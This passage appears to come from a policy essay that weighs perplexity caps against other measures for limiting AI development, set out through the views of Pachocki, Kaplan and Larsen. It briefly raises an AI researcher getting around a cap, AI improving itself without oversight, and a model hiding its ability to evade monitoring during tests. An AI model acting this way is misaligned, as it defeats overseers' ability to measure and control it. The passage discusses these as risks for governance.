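The case for perplexity as a limit is weaker, though not as weak as the GPT-4o and o3 comparison suggests. Pachocki proposed common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so Kaplan's strongest objection is to a rule that no one at OpenAI proposed in quite that form. A rule that slows one route can also be worth having if another stays open. Larsen and colleagues accept nearly every criticism and add their own, but still favour a cap under a competent outside referee, because companies could amend a flawed standard more easily than agree on a first one. They also think today's base models may already be good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then get around the cap. If so, a limit on perplexity alone would fail when it was most needed.

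Kaplan would use several measures together, including overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer than perplexity to what he wants to prevent, which is AI improving itself without human oversight, but they are also easier to distort. A model that can evade monitoring might hide that ability when tested, and the company that the limit would restrain has the best data on how much AI speeds up its research. An outsider with access to the model and fresh text could check its perplexity in an afternoon.
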